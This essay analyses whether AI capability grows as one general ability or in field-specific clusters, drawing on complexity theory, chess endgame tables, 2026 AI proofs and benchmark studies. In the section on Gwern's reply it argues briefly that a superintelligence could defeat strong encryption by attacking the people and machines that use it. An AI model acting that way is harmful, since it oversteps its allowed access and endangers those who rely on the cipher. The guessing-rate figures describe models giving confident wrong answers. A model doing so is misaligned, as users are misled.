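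AI has also taken a long time to cross the human range in some games. Chess programs took about 40 years to rise from a rating of 1300, which is weak amateur level, to 2800, which is world champion level. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. But these are narrow skills in which training matters a lot, and AI Impacts warns that general ability may behave differently. In 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that the human range was a little wider than he had thought, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players.

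The width of the range also depends on what researchers measure. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with natural units, such as running speed, and often found that they differed by a factor of only two or three. In a 1960s experiment on picking the odd object out of a set, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best human learners needed 138. The best learners thus had a larger proportional lead over the children than the children had over the monkeys, but age and practice could explain much of it.

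Small differences in learning speed can produce very large differences in what people contribute. Suppose a field of mathematics contains 30 units of knowledge and gains one more each year, and nobody can do original work in it without knowing all of them.

| Units learned per year | Years until original work is possible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 60 |
| 1 or fewer | Never |

Somebody who learns 1.5 units a year would reach the frontier only after a normal career was over, and somebody who learns one unit a year would never reach it, however long they lived. Learning speed varies smoothly in this example, but anyone below a minimum speed contributes nothing. That minimum applies to one kind of work and rises if the field grows faster, so it doesn't mark the start of general intelligence.

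Evidence for such a minimum is hard to interpret. Most people could not have discovered general relativity, but people chose that example because it is at the very top of human achievement, so it would be out of reach for most people even if the range of human ability were narrow. A score of 0 on the Putnam may only mean that the questions were too hard to distinguish between the weaker entrants, whose scores would differ on an easier paper. Mathematicians also specialise and work together, so they don't need to know their whole field, and a student can contribute an example or find an error without being able to write the main proof. Lean may lower the minimum further because it checks proofs by computer, so collaborators can use a small result without first asking how much else its author understands.

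## Which facts a superintelligence could work out

A superintelligence could learn a subject far faster than any mathematician and still lack a fact it needed. To compute a fact, rather than look it up or measure it, a system has to meet four conditions:

1. The available data determine the fact.
2. Some procedure leads from the data to the fact.
3. The system can afford to run the procedure.
4. The system can find the procedure.

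Each condition can fail while the ones before it hold, and each failure needs a different remedy.

| What is missing | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A stranger's childhood nickname that nobody recorded | New data, for instance from asking the stranger |
| A procedure | Whether a computer program will ever stop, for every possible program | Settling for answers about some programs |
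| Computing power | The exact behaviour of a thousand interacting electrons | An approximation, or a different kind of computer |
| A way to find the procedure | A short proof that nobody knows how to look for | Better ideas about where to look |

Data determine a fact if the fact is the same in every possible world that fits the data. If a stranger's childhood nickname left no trace, the data fit "Midge" and "Tiger" equally well. A system could still learn which nicknames are common, but if the most common one belongs to one child in fifty, its best guess will be right one time in fifty, however long it computes.

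The halting problem is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, and no procedure can solve it for every program. If a perfect predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the prediction. Any prediction about this program would be wrong, so a perfect predictor can't exist. A superintelligence that runs on a computer is also a program, so there will always be some programs for which it can't tell whether they stop. But programmers often prove that particular programs stop, and a superintelligence could presumably do this for many more.

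Physicists can model electrons by solving Schrödinger's equation, but an exact description needs a number for every joint arrangement of all the electrons, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially as electrons are added. With only ten points along each dimension of space, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million joint arrangements, and the 28 electrons in a tiny piece of salt crystal have 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A thousand electrons have 10³⁰⁰⁰. A quantum computer could in principle hold the salt crystal's state in 280 error-free quantum bits, so this limit depends partly on the type of machine.

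In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Landau-Siegel zeros, which would have upset the expected pattern of prime numbers, do not exist. Number theorists had tried to prove this for decades. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the proof was eight pages long, and Ben Green of Oxford cut it to five. An expert can check five pages in hours. But if five pages hold 10,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, so nobody could have found the proof by trying them all.

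Better reasoning helps most with finding procedures, including more efficient ones, but it can't replace missing data. A purely general improvement in reasoning would therefore raise a system's ability in mathematics much more than its ability to guess strangers' nicknames. The system would still be better in some fields than in others, even if one general process produced all its abilities.

### What more computing power buys

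Some problems take more time than others whatever method a computer uses. The time hierarchy theorem, from the 1960s, states that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about *n*³ steps, where *n* is the size of the input, that no program can solve in *n*² steps. Other problems take exponential time, so the number of steps multiplies each time the input grows by a fixed amount. One example is working out which player can win from a given position in a version of chess that allows boards of any size.

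The table shows what a system would gain from a million times more computing power if it kept using the same method.

| Steps needed | Largest manageable problem |
|---|---|
| *n*² | 1,000 times larger |
| *n*³ | 100 times larger |
| *n*⁴ | 32 times larger |
| 2^*n* | 20 units larger |

If the original system could handle 50 units of an exponential problem, the new one could handle 70.

The theorem guarantees that hard problems exist, but researchers have rarely been able to prove that a familiar problem is hard. AI has begun to change this. Multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) takes up most of a neural network's running time. The school method needs about *n*³ steps for two *n*-by-*n* tables. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so no superintelligence will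 find a method with a lower one. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means that tables with 10,000 rows need about a billion steps instead of a trillion.

The most famous open question about hardness is whether P equals NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose somebody at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs. But 3 billion users can form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent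 to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

Finding short proofs is also a problem of this kind. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts a letter that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. Gödel wrote that if a machine could find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps, it could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Such a machine could quickly find any proof short enough to check, without anyone needing to know where to look.

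Most experts think P and NP differ, but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. Aaronson changed his mind within days. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP, a version of the conjecture for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent, and a day later he wrote that he felt a proof was not far away. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman argued that short proofs that were very hard to find, such as the one about Landau-Siegel zeros, strongly suggest that P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP is a claim about every possible method, and such proofs mainly show that people lacked a good one.

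Knowing whether P equals NP would also leave open which problems computers can solve in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while existing programs solve the cases people care about. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that, under the hypothesis, the time needed to determine whether a logical formula can be made true grows exponentially in the worst case. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, then calculated that this algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store such a formula. Computer scientists had to give up a basic assumption about running time, but the new algorithm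 made no practical problem faster to solve.

### Levin search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method that requires no insight, provided a computer can check the answers. It runs every possible program at once and gives a program of *L* bits a 2^(−*L*) share of the time, so each extra bit halves the share. Whenever a program produces an answer, the method checks it.

If some program of *L* bits finds the answer in *t* steps, Levin search needs about *t* × 2^*L* steps, plus time for checking. The factor 2^*L* stays the same however large the problem gets, so Levin search is as fast as the best program for the task up to a constant factor, which can be enormous.

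| Length of the program | Slowdown | Search time if the program takes one second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

A hundred bits is about 13 typed characters, and most useful programs are far longer. Levin search also shows how P could equal NP without any practical benefit. If P equals NP, Levin search already finds solutions to every solvable NP problem in polynomial time, but the constant factor in its running time may make it too slow to be useful.

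For problems with checkable answers, a system can always find the procedure eventually, so the difficulty is how long the search takes. Training can shorten the search by changing the share of time the system gives each program. If it has learned which kinds of program tend to work, and gives the right one a millionth of its time instead of 1/2¹⁰⁰, the slowdown falls from 10³⁰ to a million. Some of what mathematicians call insight may amount to choosing better shares. The single-scale view fits best if the same search habits work well in every field. If algebra and chemistry each need their own, the evidence favors the cluster view.

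### How far ahead anyone can forecast

In chaotic systems such as the weather, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once they reach a certain size. Halving the initial error then delays that point by two days. In general,

extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in measurement)

Making measurements 1,000 times finer halves their error about ten times, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This extends the forecast by only about 20 days. Forecasters would need measurements a million times finer than the original ones to extend it by another 20.

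The available data do not determine some facts, such as next month's weather. Many different states of the atmosphere fit today's measurements and lead to different weather a month later, so even perfect knowledge of physics and unlimited computing power would not be enough to predict it.

The real limit may be stricter. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each halving of the error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, the total gain would never reach four days, however fine the measurements became.

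Chaos restricts detailed predictions much more than general ones. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next summer, but July will probably be warmer than January. People can also control a system that they can't predict far ahead. A pilot can keep a plane on course through turbulence by making small corrections, without knowing every gust in advance.

### Gwern's reply

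Some writers infer from such limits that superintelligence would change little. They argue that most important tasks are computationally hard, so even the best system could handle only slightly larger versions of them than its rivals could. Its rewards would therefore be only slightly greater, and its long-run effects would be small. The writer Gwern rejects nearly every step of this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

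Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people can often manage with approximate answers or with exact answers to particular cases. The travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a list of cities, is a standard example of a hard problem. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would lose almost nothing by using such a route.

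A superintelligence may also be able to change a problem it can't solve into an easier one. A robot that can't see as well as a person can still find its way around a warehouse if somebody marks the floor. Gwern notes that America's National Security Agency has got around strong encryption by stealing keys and tampering with computers during shipping. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that some ciphers will probably resist even a superintelligence, but that this probably wouldn't protect anyone, since the system could attack the people and machines that use the cipher.

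Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at about 2882, with a 2016 program rated 3358. Ignoring draws, the program would be expected to win about 94 per cent of games but 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Neither player can search the astronomical number of possible games, but the program only has to choose better moves than Carlsen.

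Computational chemistry provides a good counterargument, because an approximate answer is sometimes not good enough there. One important property of a material is its band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have, which determines the colour of an LED, for example. The exact calculation is infeasible, so physicists use approximations. The running time of one common method grows as *N*³, where *N* is the number of electrons, and that of a more accurate method grows as *N*⁴. In the table, the faster method is assumed to take one minute for 100 electrons on a supercomputer, and the more accurate one 100 times as long.

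| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The method that needs less computation can be wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, even the most accurate version of the other method was off by 8 per cent for diamond and 11 per cent for zinc oxide. A superintelligence might find a better approximation, but there may be none that is both accurate and practical to compute for every material. The calculation also assumes a pure crystal, whereas a real sample contains impurities that no calculation can identify without data about that sample.

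Errors can accumulate when a plan relies on many such calculations. If a plan has ten steps and each works nine times out of ten, the plan works only 35 per cent of the time. But if the system can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same independent odds, the plan works 90 per cent of the time. So the chemistry argument is strongest against plans that must work at the first attempt.

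Gwern's argument convincingly answers the claim that complexity would keep a superintelligence close to human level, but it doesn't show that the system could compute every fact it needed. Much of the argument depends on the system being free to choose an easier problem, and some goals allow less of that freedom. A trader who can't predict one share can trade another, but a doctor has to find a drug that works on the patient's disease.

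### What AI results from 2026 add

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, shows how much can depend on finding the right procedure. It concerns functions built from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. It says that such a function must be reversible as a whole if it is reversible near every point, meaning that nearby inputs never give the same output. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) credit the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to it in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their computer check of the counterexample is dated the same day as the announcement.

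The formula fits on three lines. It gives the output (−1/4, 0, 0) for three different inputs, including (0, 0, −1/4), and anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm this. The rest of the check, that the function is invertible near every point, is also a short calculation.

The formula for the counterexample was hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), Terence Tao points out that the function has to satisfy about 1,300 equations, while a general polynomial of the same type has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁵⁷ such polynomials, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

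Mathematicians have since found an idea that makes the counterexample much less mysterious. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three simple factors, so it can be written in three ways as one factor times the product of the other two. Multiplying the two pieces therefore gives the same cubic from three different starting points. But a small change to the pieces never turns one of these splittings into another, so the multiplication is reversible close to each starting point. Someone who starts with this idea has a far shorter search. Neither a lack of data nor the effort of checking had ever been an obstacle.

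A change of method also brought progress on a colouring problem, which asks how many colours a plane needs if no two points exactly one unit apart may share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that the plane needs at least five colours by constructing a network of 1,581 points, which Jaan Parts later reduced to 509. An OpenAI model then raised the minimum to six by proving that any colouring with five colours would imply another kind of colouring, and that this other kind is impossible. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had expected the improvement to come from a cleverer search for a larger network.

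Designers of cryptographic schemes choose a secret key large enough to make the best known attack impractical, but usually nobody has proved that a better attack doesn't exist. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that one of Anthropic's models found on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, after the model had worked for about 60 hours, the estimated number of steps needed to attack the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, the attack would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. For the next larger version, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which would still take about 10¹⁶ years at that speed.

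In November, Anthropic released a broader result about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that cryptographers use to protect data against quantum computers. Its new attack on some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure needs a quantum computer. The amount of computation it needs is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but much more slowly than an exponential. A typical quasi-polynomial, *n*^(log₂ *n*), is 2¹⁰⁰ when *n* = 1,024, while the exponential 2^*n* is 2¹⁰²⁴.

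The attack doesn't make it feasible to break the current American standards. A group of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it would take vastly more computation against them than older attacks, which are already far from feasible, though they expect it to improve. Other results in the same release strengthened the case that lattices without the extra structure are secure. Closer study can therefore weaken or strengthen the case that a problem is hard, and a superintelligence would presumably study these problems more closely than anyone has so far.

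AI has also ruled out some possible shortcuts. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof that quantum computers have no very large advantage at working out yes-or-no properties of huge collections of random bits. Better quantum hardware will therefore not make infeasible calculations of that kind feasible.

Weather forecasting shows that people may not have used all the information in the data they already have. AFP reported in November 2026 that three-day hurricane forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI model are, on average, as good as two-day forecasts from earlier models. If errors doubled every two days, gaining that extra day through measurement alone would require observations about 1.4 times as fine. DeepMind gained it without a new kind of instrument, using a better procedure that learned from records of past weather. The gain is therefore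 mainly evidence about the ability to find better procedures. It also means that earlier forecasts were less accurate than the data allowed. Once a procedure uses all the information in the data, further improvement requires finer measurements.

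## Deriving facts, storing them and measuring them

Even when a system can work out a fact, remembering it or looking it up may be cheaper. A shopkeeper who sells boxes of 17 items at 23 pence each can multiply the numbers for every customer, or do it once and write £3.91 on a card. In general, storing an answer pays when

number of uses × (cost of deriving it − cost of looking it up) > cost of building the store + cost of keeping it

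For one customer the card is a waste of time, and for a hundred it is a bargain.

### Chess endgame tables

The rules of chess determine whether a position is won, drawn or lost with best play, so a program can in principle search for the answer. Endgame tables store these answers for every position with a few pieces left. Bojun Guo began generating the tables for seven pieces in March 2018 and finished that August, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Syzygy Bases*. They cover about 420 trillion legal positions, and there are about 90 times as many positions with eight pieces.

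The free chess website Lichess now offers part of the eight-piece set, which its *Op1* describes. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote until there is a capture. These make up 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach. The files take up 63 tebibytes, or about 69 trillion bytes. They crossed the Atlantic on three hard drives, and uploading them took two weeks.

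Lichess gives no costs, so the costs in this table are assumptions: 10 cents of computer time to search for one answer, almost nothing for a look-up, and $150,000 to build the partial table and keep it for ten years. The last column is based on the assumption that size and cost grow in proportion to the number of positions.

| | Partial eight-piece table | Complete eight-piece table |
|---|---|---|
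| Legal positions | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Size | 63 tebibytes | about 4,800 tebibytes |
| Share of eight-piece endings in real games | about half | all |
| Cost over ten years | $150,000 | $11.4 million |
| Uses needed to break even | 1.5 million | 114 million |

If visitors looked up 1,000 positions a day in the partial table, they would use it 3.65 million times in ten years, and it would easily pay for itself. The complete table would not, because it would cost 76 times as much and be used only about twice as often. A single player who checked ten positions a week would save only about $520 in ten years and would do better to search for each answer.

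Look-ups also take time, and they take longer if the builders compress the data to save space. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues found in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that the most compact format they compared was also the slowest to query.

A table can also contain answers that people would struggle to derive. At a critical point in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, only one move would have held the draw. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish this. A program from 2012 was the first that could settle it, but it has to solve each position from scratch, while the table gives the answer at once.

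Building a table is also a form of derivation. The program starts from checkmates and works backwards, marking the positions from which a player can force checkmate. When a capture reduces eight pieces to seven, the program reads the result from the seven-piece table. At the assumed prices, solving all the positions together costs far less than a millionth of a cent per position, compared with 10 cents to search one separately.

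### Stored knowledge and reasoning on the spot

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the use of what a person has already learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work things out afresh. Varying how much computation an AI system uses gives a rough way to separate the two. The quality of its quick first answer depends mostly on stored knowledge, while the improvement when it has plenty of time to think measures its reasoning. The two overlap, because good reasoning relies on learned concepts and habits.

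AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, shows how reasoning and knowledge can improve each other. Its neural network suggested promising moves without looking ahead, and a search then examined how the game might continue. The search usually chose better moves than the network's first guesses, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices. The network thus stored what the search had worked out, and the next search started from better guesses.

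Reusing earlier results can make an otherwise impractical calculation practical. In the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that stores every number as it goes finds the 50th with 48 additions, while one that recalculates the earlier numbers each time it needs them performs 12.6 billion. A superintelligence that derived everything from first principles would waste most of its effort in the same way, so even an excellent reasoner has a strong reason to store results.

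The loop works well in Go because the rules determine who won. Without a reliable check, mistakes enter the store too, and they accumulate as new results build on old ones.

### Content or architecture

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how much of intelligence consists of stored content. Hanson thought most of it does, and that a capable mind needs a vast number of separate facts and methods that take a long time to gather. He praised Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts by hand since 1984. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered more. People and chimpanzees have similar brains, yet only people built a technological civilisation, so he expected a few design improvements to make an enormous difference.

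Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. It started with only the rules of Go, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that success at one game is little evidence about a general mind, which needs many different tools. Go is also an unusually favourable case, because the rules contain all the information a player needs.

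Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. The programs that define and train a model are short compared with its weights, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes and hold what the model learned from trillions of words. Hanson was right that broad competence takes a lot of content. But nobody entered that content by hand, and models learned it with one method for almost every subject, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

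A theorem seems to favour Hanson. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved in 2006 that a program can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity only if the program is itself about that complex. A sequence here is an endless string of zeros and ones that some program can generate, and its complexity is the length of the shortest such program. A predictor has learned a sequence once it stops making mistakes. The proof has three steps:

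1. Take any predictor and build a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every digit wrong.
2. The program for this sequence consists of the predictor plus a few lines that reverse its answers, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
3. A predictor that can learn every sequence of up to 1,000 bits of complexity must therefore have about 1,000 bits itself. Otherwise this sequence would be among those it should be able to learn, and it can't.

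The theorem rules out a short program that can learn everything, even with unlimited time and data. It does not show that a mind needs to start with many facts. For example, a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever is very complex, but a simple program that looks for repetition will learn it, because the data supply the digits.

Legg also describes a short program that can learn any sequence whose *n*th digit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute, at least from some point on. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and they probably include few of the patterns people care about. However, the short program is far too slow to use because, like Levin search, it tries vast numbers of other programs. In practice, a predictor needs built-in or previously learned knowledge mainly to save time. This is another example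 of the break-even rule, and it leaves open whether the knowledge should come from programmers or from training.

### What models store and what they can recall

A language model's weights can store a limited amount of information. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this limit by training models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights could hold 25 gigabytes of facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But storing Lichess's 63-tebibyte table would take about 277 trillion weights, so a chess-playing language model would do better to consult the table.

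A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the missing name or date and seeing whether it could fill that in. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four differently worded questions, two of them reversed. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and a reversed one which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

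The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent when answering without first reasoning in writing. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. At the middle of these ranges, a model would store about 965 of 1,000 facts, fail to recall 290 directly and recover about 150 of those by reasoning. It would still fail to recall about 140 stored facts, four times the 35 or so it had never stored.

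Rare facts were the hardest to recall. The strongest models had stored them almost as often as popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for rare facts. Wikipedia is a favourable test, because developers are likely to give it priority in training data. The results are weak evidence of how well models know a company's internal files or a small town's planning rules.

Reasoning also helped with recall in other experiments. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports substantial gains even when a model gets many attempts at each question, so reasoning does more than make its usual answers more consistent. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding the words "think step-by-step" to factual questions raised the scores of one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two tests. The same words did not help with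 mathematics, possibly because developers had already trained the models to reason well there.

Stored knowledge and reasoning are therefore less separate in language models than in a chess program with an endgame table. Better reasoning can raise factual scores in many fields at once, as the single-scale view would predict, but mostly by helping the model recall facts it stored during training. Calderon and colleagues found relatively few cases in which a model that had not stored a fact answered correctly after reasoning, and some of those answers may have been educated guesses.

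### Guessing when a fact is missing

A system that lacks a fact can look it up, measure it, admit that it doesn't know, or guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on many topics and reports how often they guess when they don't know the answer, calculated as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except those for the two GPT-6.2 models, which come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

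| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Models that answer more questions correctly do not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly. Google's Carbon answers 58 per cent correctly, 10 points more than Argon, but it also guesses more. Carbon answers about 5 per cent of all questions incorrectly, compared with 2 per cent for Argon.

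The overall scores on this test fit the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If that is the rule, Opus 5.5, which scores 48, gets about 65 per cent right and 17 per cent wrong. It would then know more of the facts than Carbon, which scores 54, but still rank below it. Knowing facts and noticing which ones are missing seem to be partly separate abilities, though developers may also differ in how much they discourage guessing. Noticing gaps matters for the choice between deriving, storing and measuring, because a system that doesn't notice a gap has no reason to look anything up.

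### Facts that need an experiment

Some facts can't be derived and aren't on record, so someone has to measure them. Intelligence helps by reducing the number of measurements needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds has a useful effect, and each is equally likely to be the one. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If a researcher can test mixtures, each test can rule out about half of the remaining compounds, and ten tests are enough. No strategy could guarantee an answer in fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible combinations of results. A superintelligence could do better only if it already knew something about the compounds or had a test that revealed more than yes or no.

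In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models choose experiments. They designed eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data for pretraining. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI programmer, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem.

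The main measure is the computing time the best expert attempt needs to reach a result, divided by the time a model needs to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would take about 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. GPT-4 scored 0.03. Since December 2025 the best models' score has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

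A model that can predict the result of an experiment does not have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The simplest method is to predict that each score will equal the last one. No method can remove all the error, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The best models closed about half the gap between the simple method's error and this minimum. In another test, they made Claude Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments. This raised its total cost by 53 per cent and its efficiency by an estimated 38 per cent, though the efficiency gain could be due to chance. So reasoning can probably replace some measurement, but it can also raise the total cost.

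These problems suit AI well because each has a fast, accurate score and an experiment needs only one chip. On four of the problems, hiding the scoring method roughly halved the efficiency of two models, though with so few problems this could be chance. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by luck, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no wholly new component in any of them, or in any of the experts' submissions.

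TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to work on, and choosing a problem may be harder for models. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. A proposal can differ from the published work and still be good, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experimental result.

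### Which fields can stay separate

For a very strong reasoner, the differences between fields would depend on where each field's facts come from. The table shows a hypothetical breakdown of the facts a practitioner needs in three fields.

| Field | Derivable | On record | Not yet measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Tax law | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Drug development | 15% | 45% | 40% |

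A system that could derive every derivable fact but had no stored knowledge would have 90 per cent of what it needed in number theory, 20 per cent in tax law and 15 per cent in drug development. Better reasoning would raise these figures only by helping it choose better experiments. Learning one country's tax code would raise only the tax law figure, and would help little with another country's code. Its abilities would therefore fall into separate clusters.

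Access to a good library would remove much of this separation, bringing the three figures to 100, 95 and 60 per cent. A lack of public knowledge is therefore a weak barrier for a system that can search quickly and identify what it lacks, but a lack of private or unwritten knowledge is a stronger one. For example, the university administrator Toner describes knows which office can grant an exception, and an AI system would have to ask that person or learn it on the job.

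The need for measurement keeps skills in different fields separate for longest when each experiment is slow. If two drug candidates look equally good on all existing data, the system has to test them to find out which is better. Better choices could reduce the number of trials, but they wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

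## What each picture implies for forecasts and safety

Testing an AI model takes time and money, so developers sometimes have to estimate scores they have not measured. The quality of those estimates depends on whether the model's abilities rise together.

### Forecasting a missing score

The table shows invented scores, out of 100, for three successive models from one company. The company has not yet tested the newest model on biology.

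| | Coding | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Model 2 | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 70 | not tested |

All three scores rose by 15 points between the first model and the second. The third model then gained 25 points in both coding and mathematics. On the single-scale view, its biology score has probably risen by about 25 points too, to 75. On the cluster view, progress in coding and mathematics does not help predict the biology score, so the best estimate is another gain of 15 points, to 65.

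The company needs a longer record to work out how uncertain these forecasts are. Suppose that over many earlier releases the biology score rose by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that the average gain in coding and mathematics had the same mean and spread. If the two gains follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, then

forecast = 50 + 15 + *r* × (25 − 15)

standard deviation = 10 × √(1 − *r*²)

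| Assumption | *r* | Forecast | 95 per cent range | Chance of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly a single scale | 0.95 | 74.5 | 68 to 81 | 4% |
| Mixed | 0.6 | 71 | 55 to 87 | 13% |
| Separate clusters | 0 | 65 | 45 to 85 | 7% |

The single scale gives a higher forecast, and its range is about a third as wide as the one for separate clusters.

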